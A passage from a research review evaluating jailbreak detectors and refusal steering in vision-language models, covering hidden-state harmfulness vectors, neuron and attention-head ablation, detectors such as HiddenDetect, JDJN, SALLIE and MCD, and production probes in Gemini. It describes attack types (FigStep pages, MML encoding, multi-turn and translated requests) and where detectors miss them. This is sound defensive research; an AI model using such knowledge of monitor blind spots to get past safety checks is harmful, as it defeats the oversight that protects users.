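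*The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026), which tests multimodal models on requests spread over several images, describes some replies that raise safety considerations and then give the harmful procedure anyway. Like the warnings that Wei and colleagues counted, these replies are only indirect evidence about hidden states.

### Moving the hidden state of a vision-language model

In *DAVSP*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a defence that places a border around every image. They train the border to push harmful inputs one way along a "harmfulness vector" and benign inputs the other way. To check that the vector is meaningful, they also move hidden states along it directly, without the border.

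They built the vector by subtracting the average last-token state of 470 benign inputs from that of 470 harmful inputs that the model consistently refused. For a state *h*, the projection onto the vector is *s* = *v* · *h*, and the edit sets it to a chosen target:

*h*′ = *h* + (*s*_target − *s*)*v*

If *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (5, 0), the projection is 3. Raising it to 8 means adding 5*v*, or (3, 4), which gives (8, 4). In one test, Zhang and colleagues raised every projection that was below the harmful average up to that average. In the other, they lowered every projection above the benign average down to it. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-13B resisted harmful inputs, according to a language model that judged the replies:

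| Test set | Unchanged | Projection raised | Projection lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 90.1% | 95.1% | 73.7% |
| FigStep | 43.0% | 70.4% | 38.6% |

Both edits moved resistance in the expected direction on both sets. The sizes of the changes also make sense, because the model already resisted nine in ten MM-SafetyBench inputs, which left little room for improvement, and already answered most FigStep inputs, so lowering the projection had less resistance to remove. FigStep's starting value is slightly off, because the inputs were supposed to include a written safety instruction, and the paper elsewhere reports 44.2% with that instruction and 43.0% without it.

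The DAVSP test shows that the vector can influence safety behaviour, but not that recognising harm causes refusal. The model had refused every harmful input used to build the vector, so the vector mixes harmfulness with refusal, like (3, 3) in the invented example. Unlike the experiments with CARE and with the image-induced shift, the DAVSP test reports no random controls, and a disrupted reply can also count as safe. The test also leaves out benign inputs, so the higher projection may have made the model refuse harmless questions too.

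*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) took refusal directions learned from text and added them to Gemma3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5. The models refused more unsafe images, but adding the directions at the layers with the strongest effect could also make them refuse safe ones. Centring the directions prevented this. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) found that models under a strict safety instruction refused ordinary questions about images, even though their hidden states still contained the visual evidence. Suppressing the refusal-related part of those states restored many of the answers.

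### Switching off neurons and attention heads

Gan and colleagues tested whether the neurons their JDJN detector uses affect the model's behaviour. They took 500 successful attacks from JailbreakV-28K and switched off those neurons in one layer at a time. The probability that the reply would begin with "Sorry" rose from almost 0 to about 0.20 on Janus-Pro and to between 0.25 and 0.46 on LLaVA, depending on the layer. Switching off random neurons, even five times as many, never raised the probability above 0.005.

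The contrast is large, but some of it is expected because the search selected these neurons for making "Sorry" more likely when suppressed. Random neurons are therefore an easy comparison. A stronger control would switch off the same neurons during harmless requests. If the model then apologised just as often, the neurons would have little to do with jailbreaks in particular.

Two other results are less circular. In the first, Gan and colleagues ran the search on JAMLLM, a gradient-based attack, and switched off only the neurons found with one attack but not the other. On LLaVA, switching off the neurons found only with JailbreakV-28K raised the probability of "Sorry" on JAMLLM attacks to between 0.18 and 0.30. The effect in the other direction was smaller, between 0.04 and 0.11, but still far above the random level. In the second, fine-tuning a newer LLaVA model to refuse FigStep attacks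 roughly halved the share of neurons that the search selected, while fine-tuning it on an unrelated screenshot task hardly changed that share.

Even so, Gan and colleagues' test relies on one word, "Sorry", so it could count a response as a refusal when the model apologised first and then answered. Li and colleagues raise the reverse problem for their own safety neurons, since disabling them may remove the usual phrases of refusal without changing the decision. They compared the drop in refusals measured by a judge with the drop measured by a keyword count. The ratio of the first to the second ranged from 0.09 to 1.88 across models, so in some models most of the apparent loss of refusals was a change of wording.

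*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025) disabled the five attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention component) most closely tied to safety. This raised attack success by 59% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67% on MiniGPT-v2-7B. The test used only inputs that the models had previously refused, so any disturbance could only raise the rate. Comparing this result with the effect of disabling five other heads would show how much of the increase is specific to safety.

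### Scaling whole layers

HiddenDetect's evidence for a causal role is the experiment described earlier, in which scaling layers 16–29 raised the number of refusals from 33 to 49 on harmless questions containing alarming words. Jiang and colleagues do not state how many questions they used, so the refusal rates are unknown.

This test is imprecise because those 14 layers contribute to everything the model does, including reading the image and choosing its words, and larger weights amplify all of it. The extra refusals might come from a stronger refusal signal, greater sensitivity to single words such as "kill", or general disruption. They were mistakes, since the questions were harmless. They are consistent with a link between these layers and refusal, but they are not evidence that the model had become better at recognising harm.

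A more specific test would change only the component along HiddenDetect's refusal-word direction, compare the effect with that of a change along a random direction, and include harmful requests as well. It could also use the "Certainly" or "No" question from Zhao and colleagues, with the request in the picture. None of the tests in DAVSP, JDJN or HiddenDetect includes a separate question to the model about whether a request is harmful, so none can distinguish a change in recognition from a change in willingness to answer.

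### Detection without control

*Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) tested nine standard directions on compositional harm. The directions detected harmful combinations well, with AUROCs of up to 0.99, but removing the directions did not cleanly remove refusal.

A detector can therefore be useful even if its direction does not affect the model's refusals. It has to separate harmful from benign requests, and a system can then block the flagged requests whether or not the model would refuse them. This is especially useful when the hidden states distinguish a request as harmful but the model would still answer it. Because a direction can separate requests without affecting refusals, a high AUROC is a poor reason to choose it for steering. Steering needs its own tests on harmful requests, harmless requests and the quality of the answers.

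What a detector measures still affects which attacks it misses. A harmfulness probe should catch jailbreaks that only suppress refusal. But a jailbreak that makes the request look harmless to the model, as persuasive rewording seems to do on Llama2, could defeat both the probe and a detector that scores refusal words.

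## Would high test scores carry over to real use?

A detector can do well in a test without responding to harm, refusal or jailbreaks. Researchers usually take the harmful inputs from one data set and the benign inputs from another, so a detector can separate them by any difference between the data sets. Suppose the harmful inputs are FigStep's white pages with drawn headings, and the benign inputs are photographs with questions. A detector that measured only how white each picture is would have an AUROC close to 1. In real use, it would flag a scanned receipt and miss a harmful request that came with a photograph.

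### A detector that has never seen an attack

A pilot test in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* shows how large this effect can be. Hua and colleagues followed the test protocol of JailDAM, the one-class detector that applies an autoencoder to CLIP features. They fitted two simple detectors to 414 benign questions from MM-Vet v2, with no harmful examples. One scores an input by its distance to the three nearest benign examples, the other by its Mahalanobis distance to the benign examples as a group. They tested both on the remaining fifth of MM-Vet v2 (about 100 questions) and on attacks from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailbreakV-28K.

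Both detectors first used hidden states from layer 16 of LLaVA. Hua and colleagues then replaced these with embeddings from FLAVA, a model that represents images and text in one format and plays no part in LLaVA's answers.

| Detector | Source of the features | AUROC, all attacks | AUROC, FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | LLaVA | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Mahalanobis distance | FLAVA | 0.977 | 0.982 |
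| Nearest neighbours | LLaVA | 0.964 | 0.981 |
| Nearest neighbours | FLAVA | 0.887 | 0.908 |
| JailDAM | CLIP | 0.955 | 0.961 |
| GradSafe | LLaVA | 0.851 | 0.680 |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA | 0.805 | 0.577 |

A detector fitted only to MM-Vet v2 can learn what that data set's questions look like, but it has no information about harm. That was enough to do well on this test because every input from outside MM-Vet v2 was an attack. GradSafe and HiddenDetect, which look for specific signs of refusal or compliance, both did worse than the distance measures. Such a test can therefore rank a detector that recognises a data set above one that responds to harm.

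Hua and colleagues conclude that a test with one benign data set may be weak evidence of how a detector will perform in deployment, and the results support this. They also conclude that LLaVA's hidden states separate safe from unsafe inputs especially well. The pilot gives little support for the second conclusion, because FLAVA's embeddings did nearly as well with the Mahalanobis distance and neither detector had any examples of unsafe inputs.

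### What a harder benchmark changes

Hua and colleagues built a mixed benchmark for their own detectors. This shortcut is less useful there, because the benign inputs come from several sources and XSTest supplies both safe and unsafe questions. On this benchmark, two classifiers that used FLAVA embeddings had AUROCs of only 0.598 and 0.617. The first flagged 97.4% of the attacks but also 72.9% of the benign inputs. MCD, one of Hua and colleagues' contrastive detectors, had an AUROC of 0.986 on LLaVA's hidden states.

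The detectors behind this gap differed in method as well as features, since the FLAVA classifiers used k-means clustering and logistic regression instead of the learned projection and contrastive scores. The gap therefore doesn't prove Hua and colleagues' claim that a detector needs the protected model's internals. The version of JailDAM with two autoencoders reads only CLIP features and still reached 0.915. The protected model's hidden states seem to help, but features from outside it can do much better than 0.60.

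The benchmark also keeps part of the confound, because a detector could separate benign inputs with images from attacks with images by the type of picture. All 450 of the benign inputs are questions about photographs from VizWiz, while the 350 attacks are FigStep pages or pictures altered by optimisation. Only the text inputs allow a closer comparison, and the XSTest questions are the best controlled because their safe and unsafe versions differ by small edits.

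The overall AUROC is weak evidence of how well MCD performs on XSTest. The full benchmark has 1,000 benign and 900 malicious inputs, which form 900,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.986 means that MCD orders about 12,600 of them wrongly. Only 50,000 pairs compare an unsafe XSTest question with a safe one. In the worst case, all the mistakes would be among these pairs, and the AUROC on XSTest alone would be about 0.75. The true value is probably higher, but the paper doesn't report it.

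### Medical scans as attacks

Hua and colleagues also tested JailDAM itself on benign inputs unlike those it was trained on. They trained its autoencoder on 80% of MM-Vet and used MM-SafetyBench as the attacks. In the first test, the benign inputs were the rest of MM-Vet. In the second, they added text-only instructions from Alpaca and questions about medical images from the VQA-RAD data set.

| Measure | MM-Vet as the only benign set | With unseen benign data |
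|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.706 |
| Precision | 0.949 | 0.569 |
| True positive rate | 97.6% | 94.5% |

Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, fell because the autoencoder reconstructed the features of the medical questions poorly. Their average reconstruction error was 0.166, compared with 0.099 for MM-Vet questions and 0.158 for attacks, so a typical medical question looked slightly more suspicious than a typical attack. The text-only instructions contributed much less to the drop.

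The drop in precision exaggerates the problem somewhat. False alarms rose from about 52 to about 715 for every 1,000 attacks in the test, but adding benign inputs always creates more opportunities for false alarms. The paper does not report how many were added, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the larger benign set. AUROC does not depend on the ratio of benign to harmful inputs, so its fall from 0.913 to 0.706 is better evidence that the detector handled the unfamiliar questions poorly.

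### Why HiddenDetect's scores vary so much

HiddenDetect's published results differ more than those of most detectors:

| Test | Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests, average | LLaVA-1.6-7B | AUROC | 0.922 |
| Developers' test on FigStep images | LLaVA-1.6-7B | AUROC | 0.846 |
| Mixed benchmark | LLaVA-1.6-7B | AUROC | 0.901 |
| JailDAM protocol, all attacks | LLaVA | AUROC | 0.805 |
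| JailDAM protocol, FigStep | LLaVA | AUROC | 0.577 |
| JDJN's tests, three attacks | LLaVA-1.5-7B | True positive rate at up to 5% false positives | 34% to 55% |

Much of the apparent drop in the last row comes from the use of a different measure. If the scores of harmful and benign inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to a true positive rate of only about 43% at a false positive rate of 5%. Under the same assumption, the true positive rates of 34% and 55% that Gan and colleagues report would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.81 and 0.90. The 55% is for FigStep, for which Jiang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.846, so the two results for that attack may agree quite well.

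The tests also differ because Gan and colleagues used an older version of LLaVA, wrote their FigStep attacks from AdvBench requests and counted only successful attacks. Successful attacks probably produce a weaker refusal signal than failed ones, which would make them harder for HiddenDetect to catch. On the three other models in their study, HiddenDetect caught between 36% and 78% of successful attacks.

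The score on the mixed benchmark is probably high because more than half of the inputs are text from XSTest or typed FigStep questions, which HiddenDetect had also handled better than FigStep's images in its developers' tests.

The score of 0.577 is the hardest result to explain. Like the original 0.846, it comes from FigStep attacks and a version of MM-Vet, so the data should be similar. The test may have included few attacks. GradSafe had an AUROC of 0.68 on the same test but an AUPRC of 0.24, which is possible only if benign questions greatly outnumbered the attacks, and there were only about 100 benign questions. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The choice of layers could matter more, because including the wrong layers in the original experiments gave scores between 0.50 and 0.64 on FigStep images. Hua and colleagues list layers 16–29 for the mixed benchmark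 but don't say which layers they used for this test.

No single number in the table describes HiddenDetect's overall accuracy. The original average fairly summarizes the four tests it covers, but a developer with different traffic should not expect to match it.

### False alarms and the choice of benign examples

Gan and colleagues measured the effect of benign training data directly. They trained three versions of JDJN, their neuron-based detector, with the same JailbreakV-28K attacks but different benign examples. The first used MM-Vet, the second used MM-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, and the third used ordinary text-only prompts. The table gives the false positive rates:

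| Model | Benign training data | MM-Vet | MM-Bench | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-Vet | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-Bench | 16.8% | 0% | 34.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text-only prompts | 28.5% | 21.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MM-Vet | 0.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | MM-Bench | 42.3% | 0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Text-only prompts | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| MiniGPT4-7B | MM-Vet | 0% | 9.2% | 4.5% |
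| MiniGPT4-7B | MM-Bench | 73.4% | 0% | 86.5% |
| MiniGPT4-7B | Text-only prompts | 7.2% | 65.3% | 0% |

Every version had a false positive rate of 0.5% or less on the kind of data it was trained on. A developer who tested the MM-Bench version only on held-out MM-Bench questions would have seen no false alarms on MiniGPT4-7B, even though the same detector flagged 87% of ordinary text prompts. Gan and colleagues suspect that this version had learned to recognise the multiple-choice format, which restricts the answer to one of four letters.

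MM-Vet was the best training set on LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, perhaps because its questions are open-ended and varied. The version trained on it also did well on screenshots from two data sets for agents that operate phones and computers, with false positive rates of 2.2% and 1.2% on LLaVA. Its false positive rate on held-out MM-Vet questions was zero, but there were so few of these questions that the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

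Even this version flagged many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On XSTest, its false positive rate was 17% for LLaVA and 9% for Janus-Pro-7B. On OR-Bench, a larger collection of prompts that overcautious models tend to refuse, the rates were 39% and 28%. The detector also sometimes flagged ordinary text prompts, including a request to list key events of World War II.

Gan and colleagues regard XSTest and OR-Bench as stress tests, and note that strong commercial models refuse over 90% of OR-Bench prompts. They are right that such prompts are rare in ordinary use. But a detector's false alarms add to the model's own refusals, and people who often write about crime, war or medicine would encounter false alarms more often than the average user. The low false-alarm rates on MM-Vet are a better guide for a general photo assistant than for a service used by historians or security researchers.

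### When harmful requests are rare

Most of these tests contain about as many harmful inputs as benign ones, or more. In ordinary traffic, nearly all requests are benign, which greatly changes the meaning of a flag. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, then

precision = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. At the rates Hua and colleagues report for MCD on LLaVA-1.6-7B, the detector would flag about 97 of the harmful requests (97.2%) and about 1,505 of the 9,900 benign ones (15.2%). Only about 6% of the flagged requests would be harmful. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, about 0.6% of the flagged requests would be harmful.

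The same calculation for two other detectors on LLaVA-1.6-7B gives:

| Detector | Harmful requests flagged, of 100 | Benign requests flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 97 | 1,505 | 6% |
| KCD | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Learning to Detect, at 1% false positives | 49 | 99 | 33% |

The last row shows the trade-off between false positives and missed attacks. Learning to Detect's lower false positive rate makes each flag more reliable, but it misses half of the attacks. The row comes from a different test, so it doesn't show that Learning to Detect is the better detector.

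Hua and colleagues acknowledge that real traffic is mostly benign. They suggest setting the threshold to keep the false positive rate below 1%, and argue that the true positive rate would remain high because the AUROC is near 0.99. A high AUROC does not guarantee this. Learning to Detect had almost the same AUROC on LLaVA and still missed half of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. MCD might do better, but the paper does not report its true positive rate at that level.

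Whether a precision of 6% is acceptable depends on what the system does with flagged requests. If it blocks them all, about 1,500 ordinary users get no answer for every 97 attacks stopped. If it sends them to a slower, more accurate check, that check examines about 1,600 requests instead of 10,000, and most of the false alarms need not affect users.

### SALLIE: how much can a new model reuse?

A false positive rate below 1% is only useful if it holds on new data. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) examined this for small open-weight models, including Gemma-3-4B, Phi-3.5-vision and SmolVLM2-2.2B. Its detector covers jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in an input to override the application's instructions, such as a command on a web page for an assistant to forward the user's emails.

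SALLIE stores the last-token states of about 44,000 benign and 20,000 malicious examples, with text and image inputs pooled. For a new request, it finds the *k* stored states with the highest cosine similarity at each layer and computes the share that come from malicious examples. It then averages these shares over a range of layers and flags the request if the average reaches a threshold *τ*.

Suppose *k* is 5 and the range has three layers, with 5, 4 and 3 malicious neighbours. The malicious shares are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 0.8, so a threshold of 0.65 would flag the request. KCD also uses nearest neighbours, but it compares distances at one layer after a learned projection. SALLIE needs no such training, although it can compress the states with principal component analysis.

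A developer has to choose *k*, the amount of compression, the range of layers and the threshold. Azov and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them, always with separate settings for text and images:

- In the shared regime, every model uses the same settings, with the layer range expressed as a fraction of the model's depth.
- In the threshold-only regime, each model keeps the shared settings but gets its own threshold.
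- In the fully calibrated regime, each model gets its own value for every setting.

The settings were chosen on validation data to miss the fewest attacks at a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. The shared settings came from Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5. A fourth model, Gemma-4-E2B, had no influence on them, so its results test whether the settings transfer. The stored examples do not transfer, because each model represents them differently.

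The test had 1,060 benign and 1,559 malicious inputs. Azov and colleagues summarise the results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. It equals 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of attacks caught, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of missed attacks. The table gives F1 for the shared regime, and true and false positive rates for the other two:

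| Model | Inputs | Shared, F1 | Threshold-only, true / false positives | Fully calibrated, true / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Text | 0.78 | 77.5% / 4.3% | 76.8% / 6.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Images | 0.71 | 54.5% / 0% | 70.7% / 0% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | Text | 0.73 | 57.9% / 0.5% | 65.7% / 0.5% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | Images | 0.50 | 97.5% / 0% | 100% / 10.7% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | Text | 0.68 | 19.4% / 2.0% | 39.9% / 0.2% |
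| SmolVLM2-2.2B | Images | 0.43 | 22.8% / 0.2% | 28.2% / 0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Text | 0.62 | 66.7% / 2.3% | not tested |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Images | 0.68 | 96.4% / 0.7% | not tested |

F1 is a poor measure for this purpose. The test contains more attacks than benign inputs, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.75. PIShield, a text-only detector in the same comparison, came close to flagging everything. It flagged every benign input and still had an F1 of 0.70, well above HiddenDetect's 0.47.

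On images with Phi-3.5, SALLIE caught only about a third of the attacks at the shared threshold of 0.90. Lowering the threshold to 0.68 raised the share to 97.5% with no false alarms. The hidden states already separated attacks from harmless requests, but the shared threshold was too high for this model. A new threshold also greatly improved the results on Gemma-4. Gemma-3 needed different layers for images, and SmolVLM2 did badly with every setting, so a developer can't assume that the shared settings will work on a new model.

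More calibration did not always help. For images on Phi-3.5, full calibration chose a threshold of 0.06, so SALLIE flags a request when as few as 6% of its neighbours, on average, are malicious. This threshold kept false positives within the 0.1% limit on the validation data, where all 1,000 benign inputs with images came from one collection. On the test data, the false positive rate was 10.7%, about a hundred times the limit. The rate ranged from 5% on MM-Vet to 37% on LLaVA-Bench, a small set of open-ended questions about images. Extra settings give the search more ways to fit one benign data set.

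The best result had no false alarms among 460 benign inputs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.8%. If it were that high and 1% of requests were harmful, only about 55% of flags would be correct.

The image test has the same confound between data sets. The attacks are FigStep pages, screenshots with planted instructions, and prompts drawn as text, while the benign inputs come from visual question-answering benchmarks. Some MM-Vet questions involve text in pictures, but the test includes no harmless instructions in the attackers' formats. SALLIE may also have been trained on FigStep images, although FigStep was meant to be unfamiliar. Its training data include 6,000 image attacks from JailbreakV-28K, which contains FigStep images, and the published list does not mention removing them.

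The text test is fairer than the image test because its prompt injections and benign examples come from the same three sources. The highest true positive rate for text in either calibrated regime was 77.5%, well below the best image results. This gap may exist because text attacks are harder to detect, or because the image scores partly reflect the types of picture.

### What happened when another team tested older detectors

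Azov and colleagues ran HiddenDetect and KCD on the same test. They set HiddenDetect's threshold to allow at most 0.1% false positives on the validation data. At that threshold, it flagged none of the benign inputs with images but only about 38 of the 646 image attacks, for an F1 of 0.11. Its F1 on text was 0.65. A strict threshold lowers detection for any method, and without an AUROC we can't tell whether a looser one would have worked. Azov and colleagues also describe HiddenDetect as measuring distance from benign reference points. The published method doesn't work that way, although they write that they used its public code.

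KCD's false positive rate depended heavily on how the threshold was set. With the rule from KCD's developers, it flagged 93% of benign image inputs on Phi-3.5 and 94% on Gemma-3. Hua and colleagues had reported a false positive rate of 10.1% on LLaVA-1.6-7B for text and images together. With a stricter rule, the rates for images fell to 9% on Phi-3.5 and 34% on Gemma-3. Results also varied between training runs. Over three runs on Gemma-3, the F1 for text was 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32.

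Both teams set thresholds on data they held back from the test, and both then saw more false alarms than they would want in a deployed system. This isn't a replication, because the models and training data were different and a competing team had set up the detector. A held-out set protects against overfitting only to the extent that it resembles later traffic.

The comparison also included GPT-4.1-Mini, which judged each input by writing an answer and had no training for the task. It caught 87% of attacks and flagged only 0.2% of the benign inputs with images and almost none of the benign text. At these rates, most of its flags would be correct even if only 1% of requests were harmful. However, it missed about a third of the FigStep images, and using it requires a call to an external model for every request.

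SALLIE avoids that call, but its own search can be slow. For image inputs on Phi-3.5, finding the neighbours took 1.7 seconds, while the language model's forward pass took 0.3 seconds. On Gemma-3, compressing the states to 64 numbers would cut the search from one second to less than 0.05 seconds, with almost the same accuracy on the validation data. The stored examples take up 3 to 11 gigabytes per model.

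### Probes in a commercial system

Developers have started to use similar detectors in products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. All of its authors work at Google DeepMind, so this is the developer's own account. It is important evidence that activation probes can be practical in a large commercial model, which the experiments on open-weight models cannot show.

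Kramár and colleagues tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing probes failed to generalise when the input changed in ways common in production, and the change from short to long inputs was particularly difficult. They designed new probe architectures for long inputs, but found that broad generalisation also required diverse training data. This agrees with the results for JDJN, where the choice of benign examples could change the false positive rate from almost zero to more than 80%.

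Longer inputs can cause more false alarms. Suppose a probe scores every token and flags the input if any score exceeds a threshold, and each benign token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding it. If the tokens were independent, a benign input of 100 tokens would be flagged about 1% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 63% of the time. Averaging the scores avoids this, but a short harmful passage then has little effect on the average. Detectors that read only the last token have a different problem, because one hidden state has to carry the relevant information from the whole conversation.

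Kramár and colleagues also found that combining probes with prompted classifiers, which are language models instructed to judge the input, gave the best accuracy while using little compute. This fits the base-rate example, where a lightweight detector can reduce the number of requests that need a more compute-intensive check.

The abstract of their paper lists tests with long inputs, multi-turn conversations and adaptive red teaming, but it does not mention images. The deployment is therefore evidence for probes in a commercial language model, but it does not show whether such probes recognise harm in images. Images would add further distribution shifts, such as screenshots, scanned documents and several pictures in one conversation. The image tests of HiddenDetect, JDJN and SALLIE cover only some of these, and none uses a sample of real traffic.

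## How well do detectors hold up against unfamiliar and adaptive attacks?

A deployed detector will face attacks its developers have never seen. Some are unfamiliar attacks by people who are trying to fool the model and may not know a detector exists. Others are adaptive, where the attacker knows how the detector works and designs the input to get past it too. Some detectors do well against most unfamiliar attacks, although one well-chosen disguise can defeat them. Adaptive attacks are far more damaging. In a comparison on text-only models, they got past HiddenDetect almost every time.

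### Results by type of attack

Liang and colleagues report average results for Learning to Detect and competing methods, but the results vary widely between attacks. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.6-7B on the six attacks, none of which was used to train Learning to Detect.

| Attack | Type | HiddenDetect, AUROC | GradSafe, AUROC | Learning to Detect, AUROC | Learning to Detect, true positives at 1% false positives |
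|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | Image illustrates the harmful topic | 0.989 | 0.811 | 0.999 | 98.0% |
| FC-Attack | Request drawn as a flowchart | 0.910 | 0.775 | 0.990 | 47.7% |
| JOOD | Input changed into an unusual form | 0.907 | 0.663 | 0.967 | 44.3% |
| MML | Request encoded across image and text | 0.327 | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0% |
| VAJM | Image altered by optimisation | 0.968 | 0.533 | 0.996 | 79.7% |
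| UMK | Image and text altered by optimisation | 0.837 | 0.035 | 0.976 | 22.3% |

HiddenDetect is nearly perfect on HADES, where the harmful topic stays easy to recognise, but worse than random guessing on MML. GradSafe is nearly perfect on MML but fails completely on UMK.

An average over six attacks describes an attacker who picks one at random, but a real attacker can try several and needs only one to work. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference for safety classifiers that read the request itself instead of hidden states. Eleven encoding attacks had average success rates of 17% to 20% against the best single classifier, but at least one of them worked for 66% of the harmful requests to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 82% of those to InternVL3-8B. A detector's worst result in the table may therefore matter more than its average.

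### Why a disguise can defeat refusal words

MML hides a request so that the model has to piece it together from the image and the text. Liang and colleagues published three sets of HiddenDetect results for this attack, the earliest in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*:

| Model | October 2025 paper | Later paper, main test | Later paper, over 2,300 attacks |
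|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.453 | 0.327 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.337 | 0.570 | 0.616 |
| CogVLM | 0.913 | 0.695 | 0.752 |

The exact values are unstable, but HiddenDetect never does much better than guessing on LLaVA or Qwen2.5-VL. Its AUROC for HADES on LLaVA barely changed across the same three tests (0.9975, 0.989 and 0.992), so only certain attacks produce unstable values.

HiddenDetect may miss encoded requests because it looks for refusal words before the model writes anything. The model may have to decode such a request before the harm becomes apparent. If it does this only while writing its answer, refusal words would not be expected to stand out beforehand.

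That would explain an AUROC close to 0.5, but not one of 0.327. The puzzle may also raise the scores of words related to the task, such as "list" or "title", which would lower HiddenDetect's cosine. An encoded attack could then score lower than an ordinary question about a photograph. Decoding the middle layers during an MML attack would show whether this happens.

Disguising a harmful request does not always work, even against a detector of this kind. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, ran HiddenDetect on text-only models with harmful requests translated into Zulu. Its AUROC was 0.921 on Llama2-7B and 0.943 on Vicuna-7B, but only 0.524 on Llama3-8B. The high scores may have little to do with harm, because a model that handles Zulu badly might be about to apologise for not understanding. Running the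 detector on harmless requests in Zulu would help test this explanation.

For requests reworded to persuade the model, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.432 on Llama2 and between 0.81 and 0.84 on the three other models. The low score on Llama2 fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that Llama2 represented most such requests internally as harmless.

### What Learning to Detect's high scores show

Learning to Detect reads the same hidden states as HiddenDetect, yet it achieved an AUROC of 0.965 against MML on LLaVA. The states therefore contain information that separates encoded attacks from benign questions, even when refusal words do not reveal it. Since its probes were trained only on plain requests, this is good evidence that they respond to more than the attacks their developers knew about. JDJN detected 94% of attacks from an unseen image-based method on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which also supports this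 conclusion.

It is less clear whether the probes recognise the harm behind the disguise. They might be responding to the puzzle format, since the benign questions came from MM-Vet v2 and none used that format. Researchers could test this by encoding harmless requests in the same way and checking whether the detector flags them.

Liang and colleagues partly tested whether unfamiliar but harmless requests trigger the detector, using university-level questions about art, computer science and mathematics. On all three models, the questions had average scores similar to those of MM-Vet v2 and well below those of the attacks, so an unfamiliar subject is not enough to trigger the detector. But these are ordinary exam questions, and an unusual task may still score high. In one example from the paper, a harmless request to write code that reproduces a figure scored higher than an encoded attack.

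The October 2025 paper reports an AUROC of 1.0000 on MML for all three models. The later paper reports 0.965 on LLaVA, 0.925 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.880 on CogVLM. Even these lower values overstate how useful the detector would be at a strict threshold, because it caught none of the MML attacks on any model at a false positive rate of 1%.

A detector can have an AUROC of 0.965 and still catch no attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate if the attacks all have similar scores and a few benign questions score higher. On LLaVA, the benign question outscores the attack in 3.5% of pairs. If every attack had the same score, about 14 of the 400 benign questions would score above all the attacks. Only four false alarms are allowed at 1%, so the threshold would have to be higher than the attacks' scores.

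At a looser threshold, which Liang and colleagues set to flag about 10% of benign questions, the detector appears to catch nearly every MML attack on LLaVA. Its F1 score was 0.955, close to the 0.952 that would result from catching every attack at a false positive rate of 10%. HiddenDetect, with its threshold set the same way, caught no MML attacks on any of the three models, for an F1 score of 0.

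The choice of plain harmful requests for training also affects how well this attack is detected. On CogVLM, replacing AdvBench with HarmBench raised the AUROC on MML from 0.880 to 0.960. The averages over all six attacks changed by less than 0.015, so a developer who looked only at them would have missed most of this improvement.

### Attacks spread over several turns

An attacker can also spread a harmful request across a conversation, starting with innocent questions and getting more specific with each turn. No single message has to look very different from an ordinary request. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* tested MCD and KCD on such conversations from a dataset called SafeMTData. Hua and colleagues added between 0 and 50 of these conversations to the training data and tested each version of the detectors on the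 same 100 others, with five runs per setting.

Performance improved sharply after five to ten examples, and precision on the original data remained reliable. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to block a new attack quickly, because ten examples are few enough to write by hand, although the developer can write them only after someone has noticed the attack.

It is surprising that ten examples are enough. KCD compares a request with its 50th-nearest malicious example, and after ten examples are added to about a thousand, the 50th-nearest can be no closer than the 40th-nearest was before. If Hua and colleagues kept this setting, most of the improvement must have come from retraining the projection that KCD applies to the hidden states.

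MCD has a different difficulty. It needs the inverse of a covariance matrix for each dataset, but ten examples in 256 dimensions vary in at most nine directions, so the matrix has no inverse. Hua and colleagues solve this by mixing the measured matrix with a simpler one:

*Σ*_mixed = (1 − *λ*) *Σ*_measured + *λ* *v* *I*

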